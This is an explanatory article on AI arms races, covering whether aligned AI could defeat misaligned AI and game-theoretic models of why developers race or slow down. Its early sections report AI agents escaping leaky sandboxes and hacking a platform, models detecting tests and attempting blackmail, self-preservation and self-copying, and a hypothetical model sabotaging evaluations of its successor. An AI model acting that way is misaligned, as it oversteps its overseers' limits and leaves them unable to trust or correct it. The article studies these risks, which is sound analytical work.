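# Could "good" AI systems win an arms race against "bad" ones, and could an advanced AI shut down all AI systems, including itself?

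## What are "good" and "bad" AI systems, and what would winning mean?

An AI arms race is a competition in which companies or states hurry to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. People also use the phrase for a struggle between AI systems, some of which do what people want and some of which don't. Both meanings come up in arguments about catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes deaths on an enormous scale or leaves people unable to steer their own future. One hopeful reply is that good AI systems will beat the bad ones. A stranger idea is that an advanced AI might end the competition by shutting down every AI system in the world, including itself.

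The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. Some of those the report cites find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger early. Loss of control would require a system capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The labels "good" and "bad" refer to the second of these, a system's propensity to cause harm.

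### Aligned, misaligned and misused

The technical word for a good system is "aligned". *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described the standard example of a bad system, one that works to fill the future with paperclips while humanity wants human flourishing.

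This definition covers what a system is trying to do, not how well it succeeds. If an assistant buys apples because it thinks its employer likes them, but the employer actually prefers oranges, Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned. An aligned system can also misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. The last mistake matters a good deal once AI systems do AI research.

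An aligned AI tries to do what its legitimate overseers intend, within the limits they set. The definition here specifies "legitimate" because an operator may be a criminal. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. "Misuse" refers to cases where an obedient system does harm because hostile people control it.

A similar division appears in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches skilled people at most mental work. The paper sorts severe harms by which actor, if any, has bad intent. Misuse is when a user tells the system to do something harmful against the developer's wishes, and misalignment is when the system itself knowingly acts against the developer's intent. Other harms involve no bad intent. Some are mistakes, as when an AI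 running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. Others arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, so that correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm. The categories overlap in practice. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

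Words like "knowingly" and "intent" don't imply malice here. Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly enough to cover a bias learned in training, and even a model that has learned in training to regard some harmful action as good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with people's intentions. It defines the relevant capabilities, including deception, only by observable outputs and assumes nothing about consciousness.

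Ordinary training failures can produce a misaligned system. In one experiment described in the Safety Report, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was correct, but did not make it more accurate. More generally, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, argues that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often set the other variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible, even though nobody designed the system to be hostile.

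Solving misalignment would not solve misuse, and it might make misuse worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think techniques without this drawback are possible in principle. A system that reliably does as it is told is a better tool for someone who means harm, so the "bad" side of a contest could include aligned systems with malicious owners.

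By late 2026 AI systems are capable enough for these distinctions to have practical consequences. Developers run them as agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that agents reliably failed at longer tasks. That judgement is now out of date. In July OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a November paper on companies handing AI research over to AI, reports that misaligned agents have also tried to hack government websites. Testing has become harder too. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), models can now often detect a test, and in controlled experiments they have attempted blackmail, self-preservation and copying themselves out of their developers' control.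 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, is probably the best-known sceptic about these risks. In *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*, Park (2026) reports his view that current AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated, but even he makes an exception for mathematics and software.

People disagree about whether the Hugging Face agents were "bad AI". LeCun blamed the incident on poor design and oversight. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, adding that the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to hold the agents, were leaky. He may well be right about the sandboxes. But overseers use a sandbox to set a limit, and a system that escapes through a hole in it has crossed that limit. On the definition above, that is misaligned behaviour,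 even if the sandbox was badly built.

### The race and the contest

The developer race is the competition between companies or states to build more capable AI first. The contest between systems is conflict or competition among AI systems that already exist. People can easily confuse the two and assume that if responsible people win the race, good AI wins the contest.

Suppose a careful company builds the world's most capable model six months before anyone else. The model is misaligned, but it recognises the company's tests and behaves well until they end. The company then sets it to work on designing the next model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes a "misalignment cycle" that may follow, in which the first model sabotages the evaluations of its successor, the developer fails to notice that the successor is also misaligned, and each generation is more capable than the one before.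 The company has won the race against other developers, but it is running the world's strongest misaligned system on its own computers and has given that system a research budget.

In *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written as a story, the fictional front-runner OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of other companies and wants to win "twin arms races", one against China and one against its American competitors. In one ending, OpenBrain learns that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) returns to the same world but, among other changes, gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals that are only a month behind. With rivals that close, a company might be more reluctant to switch off its best model.

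### Why rivals rush

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has a standard model of this pressure. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, includes one about two companies, NovaMind and Chronos AI, about to release systems that manage power grids and logistics. Each can delay to finish its alignment work, or rush. If both delay, they release safer systems, split the market, and both do well. If only one rushes, it wins nearly all the business, and the cautious company gets its worst result. If both rush, neither gains that advantage, and the public gets two poorly checked systems.

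In each cell of the table below, the first number is NovaMind's payoff and the second is Chronos's. The numbers only rank the results, from 3 (best) to 0 (worst).

| | Chronos delays | Chronos rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **NovaMind delays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **NovaMind rushes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Chronos delays, NovaMind gets 2 by delaying and 3 by rushing. If Chronos rushes, NovaMind gets 0 by delaying and 1 by rushing. So NovaMind does better by rushing whatever Chronos does, and the same is true for Chronos. Both therefore rush and get 1 each, although they would each get 2 if both delayed.

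The cell where they end up is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each gain by informing on the other. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023) defines it by the condition T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting on a partner who cooperates, R the payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, and S for cooperating with a defector. In the table these are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

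The conclusion depends on that ordering, and Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, deny that it fits a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing for it invites war between great powers, and a hurried winner may lose control of what it has built. Rushing alone is then less attractive, which we can represent by lowering the 3s in the table to 1. NovaMind now prefers to delay unless it expects Chronos to rush. Both cells on the diagonal are equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on whether they trust each other. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. It leaves much more room for agreement than a prisoner's dilemma does, although trust between rivals is scarce.

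### How a contest could end

If AI systems came into conflict, "winning" could mean several things. In the most complete victory, one side wins for good, and that side could be the misaligned one. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* describes how a group of coordinated defensive AIs might form what the researcher Dan Hendrycks calls an "AI Leviathan". This would in effect be a singleton, a single power without rivals. It could permanently prevent misaligned AI from causing ruin, but it would also concentrate power so extremely that people who share that goal might still dread the result.

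Containment is a more modest victory, in which misaligned systems keep appearing and other systems keep catching them, much as police deal with crime without abolishing it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) expresses the hope that AI systems skilled at cooperation would together rein in power-seeking ones. But containment has to keep working, and even one failure may be too many if it causes enough harm.

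If neither side can remove the other, power may stay divided, with each side holding some of the computers, money or influence and no agreement between them. Or the sides may settle by agreeing to terms. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio doubts that people could count on a settlement with superintelligent AI. He argues that deals hold only when neither party can defeat the other with high enough certainty.

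*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a similar idea as a game between people and an AGI. People either trust the AGI or shut it down first, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. The result depends on Δ, which is roughly how much better the AGI does by confrontation than by cooperation. When Δ is below zero, the AGI does better by cooperating, people lose its benefits if they shut it down needlessly, and trust with cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium. When Δ is zero or more, the AGI has no incentive to cooperate. People anticipate this, and the only equilibrium is conflict, with heavy losses for both. Δ depends on the AGI's goals and its chances in a fight, and in real life people might not know either.

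Finally, everyone could lose. Bengio says of the rivalry between the United States and China that if humanity loses control to a superintelligent AI, it won't matter which political system anybody preferred. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can also make people lose control without any AI gaining it. So two competing sets of AI systems could wreck the things people depend on and leave no one in charge.

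### LeCun's claim

LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and was later Meta's chief AI scientist, has been saying for a decade that good AI can deal with bad AI. He made an early version of the argument in a February 2016 Facebook post, which Muehlhauser reproduces and which LeCun marked as not really serious. He wrote that if someone built a malevolent AGI, people could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. With equal computing resources, he argued, the narrow AI would win because it could use all of them for the fight, while the AGI would have to spend some on taking over the world.

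By 2019 he was making the argument seriously. In the online exchange *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he argued that a machine designed solely to neutralise an evil superintelligence "will win every time", again given similar computing resources. He compared such defenders to police with jurisdiction over AI systems but not people.

LeCun made this argument most fully in a TIME interview in January 2024. He wanted developers to release AI as openly as possible, so that progress would be fast and the "bad guys" would always trail behind. After that, he said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI". If an AI behaves badly, through poor design or because someone made it do so, smarter good AIs will take it down, as police or armies would. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which open release would take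 away. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons, yet the police still have a legal monopoly on force. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because a legal monopoly is of little use to police who are outmatched.

LeCun's reason for expecting the good side to win has also changed. In 2016 and 2019, he argued that the defender would win because it was specialised, and that equal computing power would be enough. In 2024, he argued that it would win because it was smarter, which assumes that the good side is already ahead. Both versions rest on his belief that dangerous systems will be rare. He argues that evolution gave some social animals a drive to dominate, and that intelligence alone does not produce one. He also argues that people will set the goals of AI systems and would be foolish to include domination.

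Critics mostly accept that defensive AI could help, but they disagree with LeCun about what has to be true first. AISafety.info lists two conditions. People must learn how to align the defensive AI reliably, which nobody yet knows how to do, and that AI must consistently keep a strong strategic advantage over any unaligned one. The second condition depends partly on whether the relevant technologies favour attack or defence, and partly on the "alignment tax", the extra burden of making a system safe.

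The 2019 debate had already touched on the first of these conditions. In his summary, Bengio read Russell as fearing that armed defensive robots might leave people worse off, since those robots could be misaligned too. He guessed that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was not. Bengio's later essay disputes the popular argument that good AIs would win because there are more good people. He writes that an owner's goodwill does not guarantee that the owner's AI will behave well, and that a majority does not guarantee victory when the attacker chooses the weapon. For example, a rogue AI could secretly prepare a pathogen and release it all at once, while the defenders were still looking for a cure.

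In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio grants that a large and diverse set of safe AIs of comparable intelligence should help to counter a rogue one. He worries most that someone will find an algorithmic improvement which, scaled up on existing computers, produces a system far more intelligent than all the others, leaving no comparable defender for a time. LeCun's answer, as Park reports it from October 2026, is that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. Gradual progress would give defenders time to adapt to each new threat, whereas after a sudden jump the outcome may depend on who made it and whether their system is aligned.

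## Why do developers race, and when would they slow down by choice?

The payoffs in the table for NovaMind and Chronos were assumed. Formal models of the developer race are attempts to derive them from factors like how much speed a developer gains by cutting corners and how much it minds losing. Their conclusions differ widely on whether a self-interested developer would ever slow down by choice. Much of the difference depends on whether developers in the model can see what their rivals are doing and react to it.

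### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal version 2016) introduced the model that much of the later work refers to. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, set at random between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works as hoped with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team can therefore win by being more capable or by taking fewer precautions, and capability matters more as µ increases.

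A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. When *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each of the *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The expected loss is ε/*n*, because the team adds ε of disaster risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. The team stops lowering its safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

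For two teams with full enmity (*e* = 1) and µ = 1.5, the formula gives a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. With five teams, the risk is 70%. If there are two teams and enmity is 0.5, they take no risk.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, better information about capabilities increases the risk of disaster. With two teams, the risk is 50% if each knows only its own capability and 52% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has little reason to be careful, because its carelessness matters only if it wins, and it would rarely win by being careful. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team can see exactly how close the next one is, and it takes just enough risk to stop the second team from gaining by cutting safety further. Its safety level is then Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability and *e* is the enmity between the teams. With full enmity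 (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the winner runs an 80% risk of disaster.

Both results have exceptions. At an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge is slightly safer than private knowledge in the two-team example (a 30% risk compared with 33%). And if teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the risk, because the best of many teams is less likely to be weak and desperate.

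The teams in this model choose their safety level only once, so they can't respond to a rival cutting corners or hold back because a rival has. This is a serious omission, because real companies watch one another for years.

### When slowing down pays

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can observe each other and change speed at any time. A firm's speed ranges from 0, a complete pause, to 1, which is racing. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle at a given time, and it rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. Pacing means keeping level with the threshold.

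Neither firm faces any danger until the more advanced one passes the threshold. After that, both face a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

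The hazard may rise as capability pulls further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard. The rest of the analysis depends on how the effective hazard compares with the loss from going slowly.

A firm that moves at speed *g* instead of 1 gives up (1 − *g*) of capability in each unit of time. If it slows down alone, this lowers its later profits at a rate of (1 − *g*)α. If its rival slows down too, the firm gets (1 − *g*)β back because its rival is less advanced than it would have been, so the net loss is (1 − *g*)(α − β). These two rates of loss are the model's two cutoffs.

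If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the danger is too small to justify even a joint slowdown, and only racing is stable. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing forever is not stable, because the firm in front would slow down even if its rival never did. Only the firm in front would do this, since the hazard depends on the more advanced firm. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

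For example, suppose α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the hazard is constant above the threshold, and the discount rate *r*, the rate at which future profits lose value, is 3. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. Two firms start together at the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5, and the profit stream is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 times the current rate of profit. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 1, but the hazard λ adds to the discount rate, so the multiple is 1/(3 − 1 + λ).

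| Hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | racing |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | pacing |

The unit of time is arbitrary, so these figures illustrate the logic and don't forecast anything. The top row is still troubling. At a hazard of 0.3, the firms run a 26% chance of disaster in each unit of time because both prefer to, not because they are trapped. The calculation includes their lost profits but leaves out everyone else's losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of those losses into account.

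In the middle row, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about alone. In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If that firm paces until its rival catches up, and the rival never stops racing, the firm gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once either has raced. The threat is credible in this middle range because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

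Faster safety research means that pacing slows firms down less. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms would pace even when the danger is much smaller. But once capability is well ahead of safety, the firms may refuse to pause, because they would face a long wait with the danger still present. At a hazard of 0.7 in the example, level firms will wait for safety to catch up only if they are less than about 0.035 above the threshold. Racing firms would open up that gap in 0.07 units of time, so in this example the chance of a voluntary slowdown would soon pass.

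### Why hidden progress makes it harder

AI companies use their strongest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model as a lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can now race for a time *L* before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival then races too, but it never catches up because neither firm can go faster than speed 1.

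In the example with a hazard of 0.7, cheating is worth 0.370 if the rival notices at once, which is less than the 0.40 from pacing. The value of cheating rises with the lag and reaches 0.40 when *L* is about 0.2. With any longer lag, the firms stop pacing, although both would still prefer it. Openness matters most between the two cutoffs, because above the upper one the lag makes no difference and below the lower one the firms race anyway. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting in outside evaluators, such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, to report on what the companies have not yet deployed.

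This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who treated knowledge about rivals as a danger, but the two models involve different kinds of knowledge. In the older model, a team learns how strong its rivals are, then decides once how much safety to give up. In the newer model, a firm learns what its rival is doing while it can still react, and the prospect of that reaction deters both from cheating. Evaluators who reported whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace would supply the useful kind of knowledge, while a public ranking that showed two companies nearly tied might supply the harmful kind.

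### Does a bigger catastrophe deter anyone?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger leads to more restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) concludes instead that a disaster that would ruin everyone has no deterrent effect, however large it is.

Two players are close to deploying AGI. The AGI is worth *V*, costs *I* to deploy, and has probability π of being aligned. If it is misaligned, both players suffer a loss of *D*. In the simplest version, the first player to deploy gets all of *V*. That player expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the other expects −(1 − π)*D*. The disaster term is the same for both, so it cancels out, and a player prefers to lead whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π.

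If *I* = 1, π = 0.5 and *D* = 10, a player will deploy once the AGI is worth more than 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the AGI is worth more than 12. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the AGI is worth 6, a player who deploys expects to lose 3, but deploys anyway because the expected loss from coming second is 5. Doubling *D* to 20 leaves the lower threshold at 2 and raises the upper one to 22, so a worse catastrophe only widens the range of cases in which players deploy knowing that they should expect a loss.

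Tan also considers players who think they are safer than their rivals, as the heads of several AI companies have said of themselves. Such a player has an additional incentive to go first, equal to *D* multiplied by the difference between the two success probabilities, so the more it fears the catastrophe, the sooner it deploys. With *D* at 10, a player who gives itself a 60% chance of success and its rival 50% would deploy an AGI even if it had no economic value.

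All this depends on the claim that holding back doesn't prevent the disaster. In Tan's comparison, if one player declines to deploy, the rival deploys at the same moment with the same chance of success or a worse one, and there is no outcome in which both wait. Tan acknowledges this, and contrasts the paper's race, which is already under way, with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players decide beforehand whether to race, and a large enough danger does make restraint stable. Tan also contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more terrible war is a better reason not to start one.

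The cancellation is arithmetically correct, but it assumes a situation that may or may not be ours. Holding back achieves little if a rival is ready to deploy today, but if the rival is a year behind, it gives safety research another year, and the disaster term no longer cancels. Tan's own formula for π makes success more likely the longer safety research goes on, but the comparison between leading and following is made at a single instant, so it leaves out the benefit of waiting.

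Sharing the prize would narrow the suicide region, because developers would lose less by coming second. In the example with *D* at 10, by the formulas, the region disappears when the loser receives about 45% of the AGI's value. That is close to an even split, which suggests that the incentive to go first is strong in this model. Tan's other remedy is to make developers privately liable for the damage.

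### Putting numbers on the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) uses assumed figures to estimate how much faster three competing AI companies go than they would under a common rule. It covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, each company devotes a fixed share of its compute (its chips and data centres) to making models more capable, and a catastrophe at any one company wipes out the stakes of all three. The companies also compete for a commercial prize, and arriving a year earlier than a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize over that rival by 2.5.

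| | Compute spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies under one common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The three companies move faster when racing than under a common rule for two reasons. Each company counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. Each also gains from speed because a head start can take the prize from a rival. This second gain disappears under a common rule, because some company gets the prize whatever the pace.

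Gan expresses this as a hurdle, the smallest reduction in total hazard that would make a company accept a month's delay. The common rule's hurdle is 0.25% and a racing company's is 8.3%. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the racing company's hurdle, but each company's failure to count all the danger from its own research also matters, because the two causes multiply each other. If only the contest disappeared, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If companies kept competing but each counted all the danger from its own research, the chance would fall to 33%.

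One company slowing down alone achieves about a quarter of the improvement from a rule that binds everyone. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two drop from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model each company still gains as much as before by going faster, and the race doesn't slow. If the audits led every company to raise safety research from 5% of compute to 25%, the companies would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, whereas under a common rule the same share of compute for safety would bring it down to 4%. A 21-point reduction is still large,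 so anyone who believed these numbers should want the audits as well as the rule.

There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would settle on 50%. The model therefore can't show that companies race this hard, only how strong their incentive must be if they do. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule lowers it to 4%, so the gap shrinks from 69 points to 21. A research share of 0.06% is also nearly a halt, and the companies still finish in 69 months only because in the model their compute doubles every six months.

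In Gan's model, if every company published every capability finding at once, they would all slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of what it added. This result conflicts with LeCun's hope that open release would speed up progress. Gan acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

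### Which game is it?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) support Katzke and Futerman's claim that the race between states is a trust dilemma. They argue against the view that a powerful state serves its own interests by racing. They start with payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept, which form a prisoner's dilemma, and revise them one at a time. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other's are symmetrical.

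| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers in the second row include a takeover by misaligned AI and a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the models at each level of ability before more capable ones replace them. The third row reflects doubts about whether a small lead would let a state dominate others, particularly if its rivals can steal or sabotage its models. In the last row, the states gain from working together on safety and from a lower risk of war, and the result is a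 trust dilemma.

The last revision matters most. In the third row, if its rival holds back, a state does equally well whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it does better by racing too. Racing never leaves it worse off, so a nervous government would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that racing is no longer strictly better in every case, but that offers little protection. A state has a positive reason to hold back only when mutual restraint becomes clearly better than racing alone, as it does in the last revision. If the final numbers are taken literally, a state should hold back when it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against taking the numbers literally, since only the order matters to their argument, but the calculation shows how much depends on the benefits of cooperation being real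 and on each side expecting the other to want them.

They decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They reply that no rival is certain to, and that racing makes a rival more likely to join in. In 2025 they also denied that a race to AGI was under way, citing modest government spending and the many leading models that companies released openly.

Fudenberg and Koh's example helps explain this dispute, because the same two firms can face different games. At a hazard of 0.3 they face no dilemma, since both prefer to race. At 0.7, they are in a trust dilemma if they can see each other's progress right away. If they see it only after a long enough lag, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would rather pace but each gains by cheating. So whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends a good deal on how well rivals can monitor each other, which people can change.

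Whether developers would slow down by choice also depends on what they believe about the risk. The firms in the model agree about the hazard, but real developers don't. A company whose leaders share LeCun's view of the risk will think it is in the top row of Fudenberg and Koh's table, where slowing down is simply a loss, while a more worried rival will see a trust dilemma. The worried company then can't rely on mutual restraint, even if it is right about the danger.

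### How people and language models play

These models assume that players calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race for money. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each player ran an imaginary company and competed against one other player. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points.

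Unsafe also paid more in each round. A player who chose it against a Safe opponent earned 2.4, while the opponent earned 0.6. Players earned 2 each if both chose Unsafe and 1 each if both chose Safe. The only drawback was that the winner might suffer a setback at the end and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

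The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People in the 90% group were no more careful than people in the 60% group, and a separate test of how much risk each person liked to take didn't predict their choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two groups, so people did take some account of the danger.

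The opponent's last move did predict Unsafe choices. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe more than doubled if the opponent had just done so. This fits the idea that restraint lasts only while both sides keep to it, although the researchers devised this analysis after seeing their first results fail. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Even then, the effect is barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113).

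The experiment also leaves out the shared danger that the formal models depend on. A setback hurt only the winner, so we can't tell from the game whether people slow down because of a danger they share, or whether shared ruin cancels out, as Tan claims. Players also knew the exact odds and could lose only their earnings from a short online game. A company's directors don't know the odds or when the race will end, and they answer to regulators, investors and employees.

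Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, later had seven language models play the same game, collected 60 runs from each, and compared them with the human data. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came very close to the human average, at 54%, but its choices followed different patterns. When the researchers sorted all the runs into eleven typical patterns of play, people appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's runs fell into three.

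These percentages are not safety scores, because a sensible-looking choice isn't enough to show that a model weighed the risk. Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not one of the seven, could follow the game at all. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Stronger models may well do better.

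The models' behaviour also depended heavily on the prompt. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was in last place (33%) than when it was leading (20%), much as the theory of falling behind would predict. When the researchers added a line describing the company's boss as someone who strongly favoured risk, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when in last place (50%). Because one line in the prompt reversed the result, it is weak evidence about what AI agents would do if a real company let them help decide how fast to go.

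## Would it be enough for a careful developer to get there first?

A careful developer that can't count on its rivals to slow down might try to get ahead of them. It would use part of its lead to work on safety, then use its advantage to stop anyone else from building something dangerous.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a lead of a year or more in superintelligence could decide a war. He compares it to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced beat Iraq, then the world's fourth-largest army, in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks even a few months could be decisive if AI systems improve one another quickly. A country with a healthy lead could also give up part of it for safety, perhaps by pausing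 for six months while its AI systems were improving fastest. In his plan, the United States would then enforce safety rules on everyone else, much as it offered countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for not building the bomb. He dismisses a treaty between equals, because either side could easily break it and race ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind views like this one: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a "decisive strategic advantage" (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to dominate the world), that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing for it. The last is in doubt. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States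 to superintelligence.

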